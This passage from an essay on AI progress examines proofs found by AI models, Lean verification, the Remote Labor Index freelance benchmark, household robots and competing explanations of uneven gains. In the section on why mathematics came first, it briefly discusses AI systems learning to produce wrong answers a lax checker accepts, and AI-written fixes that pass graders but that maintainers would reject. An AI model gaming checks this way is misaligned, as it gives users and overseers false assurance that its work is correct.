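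Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard computational problems are, lists the ingredients of a proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a tool that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to study how fast a computer can multiply two tables of numbers. One case needs a rank argument, a type of argument that turns a computation into a table of numbers and shows that a small computation could not produce a table with so many independent rows.

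The other case needs diagonalization, which Georg Cantor introduced in 1891. For any list of endless decimals, Cantor could build a number that isn't on the list by making its first digit differ from the first number's first digit, its second digit from the second number's second digit, and so on. Complexity theorists use the same idea to build a problem that every program on a list gets wrong on at least one input.

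Aaronson's first impression, a day after the release, was that both proofs compress the computation in a "highly nontrivial" step and then use diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, an elaborate programme that specialists had built with this question in mind. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on *New Scientist*.

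The named tools are decades old, but the way of preparing the problem for them seems to be new. The two companies' proofs share some ideas, which might mean that anyone who had absorbed the whole literature, as both models had, could have found the solution. Human mathematicians have also often made the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

Other proofs have a different balance of old and new ideas. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, told Quanta Magazine it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

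A result about colouring the plane goes further in the other direction. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint every point of an infinite sheet so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are too few. OpenAI's model has since shown that five are too few, by proving that any successful colouring with five colours could be turned into a better-behaved one, and that no such colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model searched for a bigger network. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but Gasarch says that using a weaker version of them to reach a conclusion about all colourings was new.

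### Consequences for the first two premises

If the VP ≠ VNP proof is entirely recombination, it is consistent with premise 1 but casts doubt on premise 2, because recombining old patterns produced a correct answer to a question that specialists had failed to answer for 47 years. A defender can reply that the question lies near the training data, since textbooks cover the permanent, the asymptotic spectrum and diagonalization. But if "near" is defined that broadly, premise 3 becomes harder to defend for any field with a large literature.

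If the compression step is a new method, premise 1 is false in at least one case.

In a sense every proof is recombination, because a Lean proof repeatedly applies a small set of logical rules to definitions and axioms. This includes Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody would call parroting. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. Good mathematics depends on choosing the right combination from a number too large to search blindly. The model evidently has some ability to make that choice, which the word "recombining" does not describe.

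Some experts still expect a limit to what AI can discover. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail even at adding up a large collection of numbers, and that a system able to fill in the details of his own proofs was a distant dream. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he did not imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, except that he believes it won't devise on its own the techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

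This version of premise 2 is better than most because it specifies a task in advance and a single proof would refute it. One reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved many problems that once looked hopeless. Aaronson won't guess whether a proof will come next week or in a year. But Fortnow also expects no human to settle the question in his lifetime, so AI's failure to settle it would not show that machines fall short of people.

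### Why mathematics came first

Having a computer discard bad combinations makes a great difference. A defender of the argument might say that the models did not choose well at all, and only tried an enormous number of combinations. But blind search would never finish, so this can't be the full explanation.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. In 30,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a program can check the proofs, it can pick out the correct one with little computation. Without the program, a mathematician would have to read thousands of wrong proofs to find it.

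The check also has to be strict. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, a checker that accepts just one in 1,000 wrong attempts will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, so only 9% of the answers it accepts are correct. Rewarding a model for those answers would mostly teach it to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Lean hardly ever accepts a wrong proof, so developers can use it both to search for proofs and to reward the model for each one it finds.

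Until recently, writing proofs in Lean was too laborious for this to work on advanced mathematics, but models can now produce the checkable proof as well as the idea. Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In 2024, volunteers led by Kevin Buzzard began translating it into Lean, which they expected to take several years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete version in 11 days, largely without help. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

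A person still has to specify what a checker should verify. Gasarch notes that a mathematician can mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the computer verifies the wrong statement. This risk is manageable for a famous conjecture, since the statement is often only a few lines long and many people can read it. In most other work, deciding what counts as success is a large part of the job, and nobody can write down in Lean what makes a good school or a fair settlement between neighbours.

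Even software, the other field where models improved early, has only partial checks. Programmers can run tests, but a fix can pass every test and still be clumsy or hard to maintain. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders accept.

Feedback in the sciences is slower. In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale reported that a language model trained on data about cells had predicted that the drug silmitasertib would, under certain conditions, make tumours more visible to the immune system. Their tests on human cells supported the prediction, so the Forum post's claim was already doubtful when the post appeared. But each such test takes laboratory work, and finding out whether the drug helps patients would take years of trials, during which a proof checker could check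 millions of attempted proofs.

### Paid freelance projects

A program cannot check most paid work, so such work is a good test of how far the success in mathematics extends. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for money. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, animated videos, small computer games and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours, although half took less than 12.

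An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must hand in finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good, with no partial credit. The best agent in the first round succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, about six.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, with flaws such as crude drawings or robotic voice-overs. More than a third were incomplete, for example a video lasting seconds when the client had asked for minutes. Others had damaged files or were inconsistent, with a house changing shape from one picture to the next, for instance. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, simple images such as logos and advertisements, written reports, and charts made with code.

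In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail whenever a task is unfamiliar, since clients did not design these projects to suit machines. But the best model still fails on nearly three in five projects. Work that someone has to look at or listen to was the hardest in 2025 and remains difficult to check automatically.

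GPT-6 Astra helped to solve open mathematical problems and, with software that kept its reasoning, played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly, but it failed to satisfy four out of five clients.

The index also excludes some of the hardest parts of a job, including work that depends on talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose success takes weeks to become clear. The lack of contact with a client makes the test harder than real life in one respect, because a freelancer who is unsure what the client wants can ask. A perfect score would show that a system could do many self-contained projects, which is an important part of the economic definition of general intelligence but far from all of it.

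### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Feedback is even slower for physical work because a robot must make each attempt in real time and may break something. Driverless taxis show that machines can do one physical job, driving on mapped roads, very well. Homes are less orderly, and each family stores household items in different places.

In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, in homes absent from its training data. Its control program, called π0.5, was built on a model trained on pictures and text. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. As the number of training homes increased, performance in new homes improved until it nearly matched that of a version trained in the test homes. The robot still made mistakes, such as struggling with unfamiliar drawer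 handles.

In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. Performance dropped when the researchers left out the data from other robots. This counts against premise 4, since the robot did not need recordings of every kind of home.

In November 2025, the company made its robots more reliable by letting them practice tasks, with people stepping in to correct them. On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how many a robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These experiments are a year old and cover short chores, so they set a lower limit on what robots can do now. Having a household robot also cook for a guest with allergies, or notice a leaking boiler, would be a much stronger test.

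### Three explanations of uneven progress

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning project Google Brain, thinks progress looks uneven because developers make it piece by piece. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that pretraining on the public web gave models a broad but shallow start, and that improving them since has been harder. To make a model good at a particular programming language or branch of medicine, researchers find or generate data on it, remove duplicates and poor text, and reword what remains. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated websites where it can practise.

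Ng says that people generalize much further than language models from far less practice, perhaps because people keep learning from feedback and take in images better. But he thinks the models are good for more than demonstrations, and he expects piecemeal work and their limited ability to generalize to keep progress rapid for many years. If he is right, models should improve most in fields where developers have recently put in the work, and only a little in fields nobody has prepared them for.

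Reed's explanation is similar but puts more weight on where practice comes from. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of the work itself. Code is the main exception, because a program on a public website is the finished product. Reed says there is no equivalent of GitHub for winning a knife fight or closing an investment deal. For most tasks other than coding, training on text is like trying to teach a chess program from commentary without any games.

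In his view, better sample efficiency would not fix this, because even a system that learns ten times as much from the same data learns nothing when there is no data. Simulation would not always help either. Customers may not form preferences about a product until they see it, so a simulator would have no preferences to copy. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A laboratory that lets AI improve itself against the laboratory's own tests might end up with a system that scores very well but disappoints its users.

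This seems to support premises 4 and 5, but Reed draws a different conclusion. He thinks machines will get the missing practice by being put to work, one industry at a time, and that the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. He predicts that even fully automated AI research would not quickly lead to superhuman ability in other fields. He expects AI to become skilled at negotiation or management only after companies have used it for those jobs and shared the results, and he expects owners of unusual data to become more powerful.

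His essay dates from May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results, but those results fit his account well because a proof checker allows unlimited practice. The ARC-AGI-3 games fit less well, unless developers trained their models on many similar games. The home robots fit only in part, because they improved with practice but also gained from data about other robots and other tasks.

The third explanation is that general ability is growing and the gaps are temporary. Reed cites the forecast *AI 2027*, which predicts that within a year of automating all coding, AI will be "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental activity. But difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty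 for machines, so even if mathematics is the hardest thing people do, AI may not soon overtake them at everything else. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, decades before a robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

A better argument for this view is that one model now writes proofs, plays unfamiliar games and completes freelance projects, and has improved at all three within a year. If the view is right, scores will keep rising even on private tests of work that nobody has trained models to do. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose from about 2.5% to about 41%, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Another increase of that size in the odds over the next 13 months would bring the rate to about 95%. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the last few projects may be harder than the first, but a score stuck near 50% at the end of 2027 would count against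 the view.

The overall score can't show which explanation is right, because a general improvement and a hundred separate ones would both raise it. Separate scores for each kind of project would be more useful. If scores for animation, architecture and data analysis rise at similar rates, including for kinds of project that developers have ignored, general ability is the best explanation. If the gains come mainly in the kinds of work for which developers build simulated workplaces, Ng is right about the method. If a model does well on the index but clients are unhappy with it until it has worked in their trade for a year or two, that would favour Reed.
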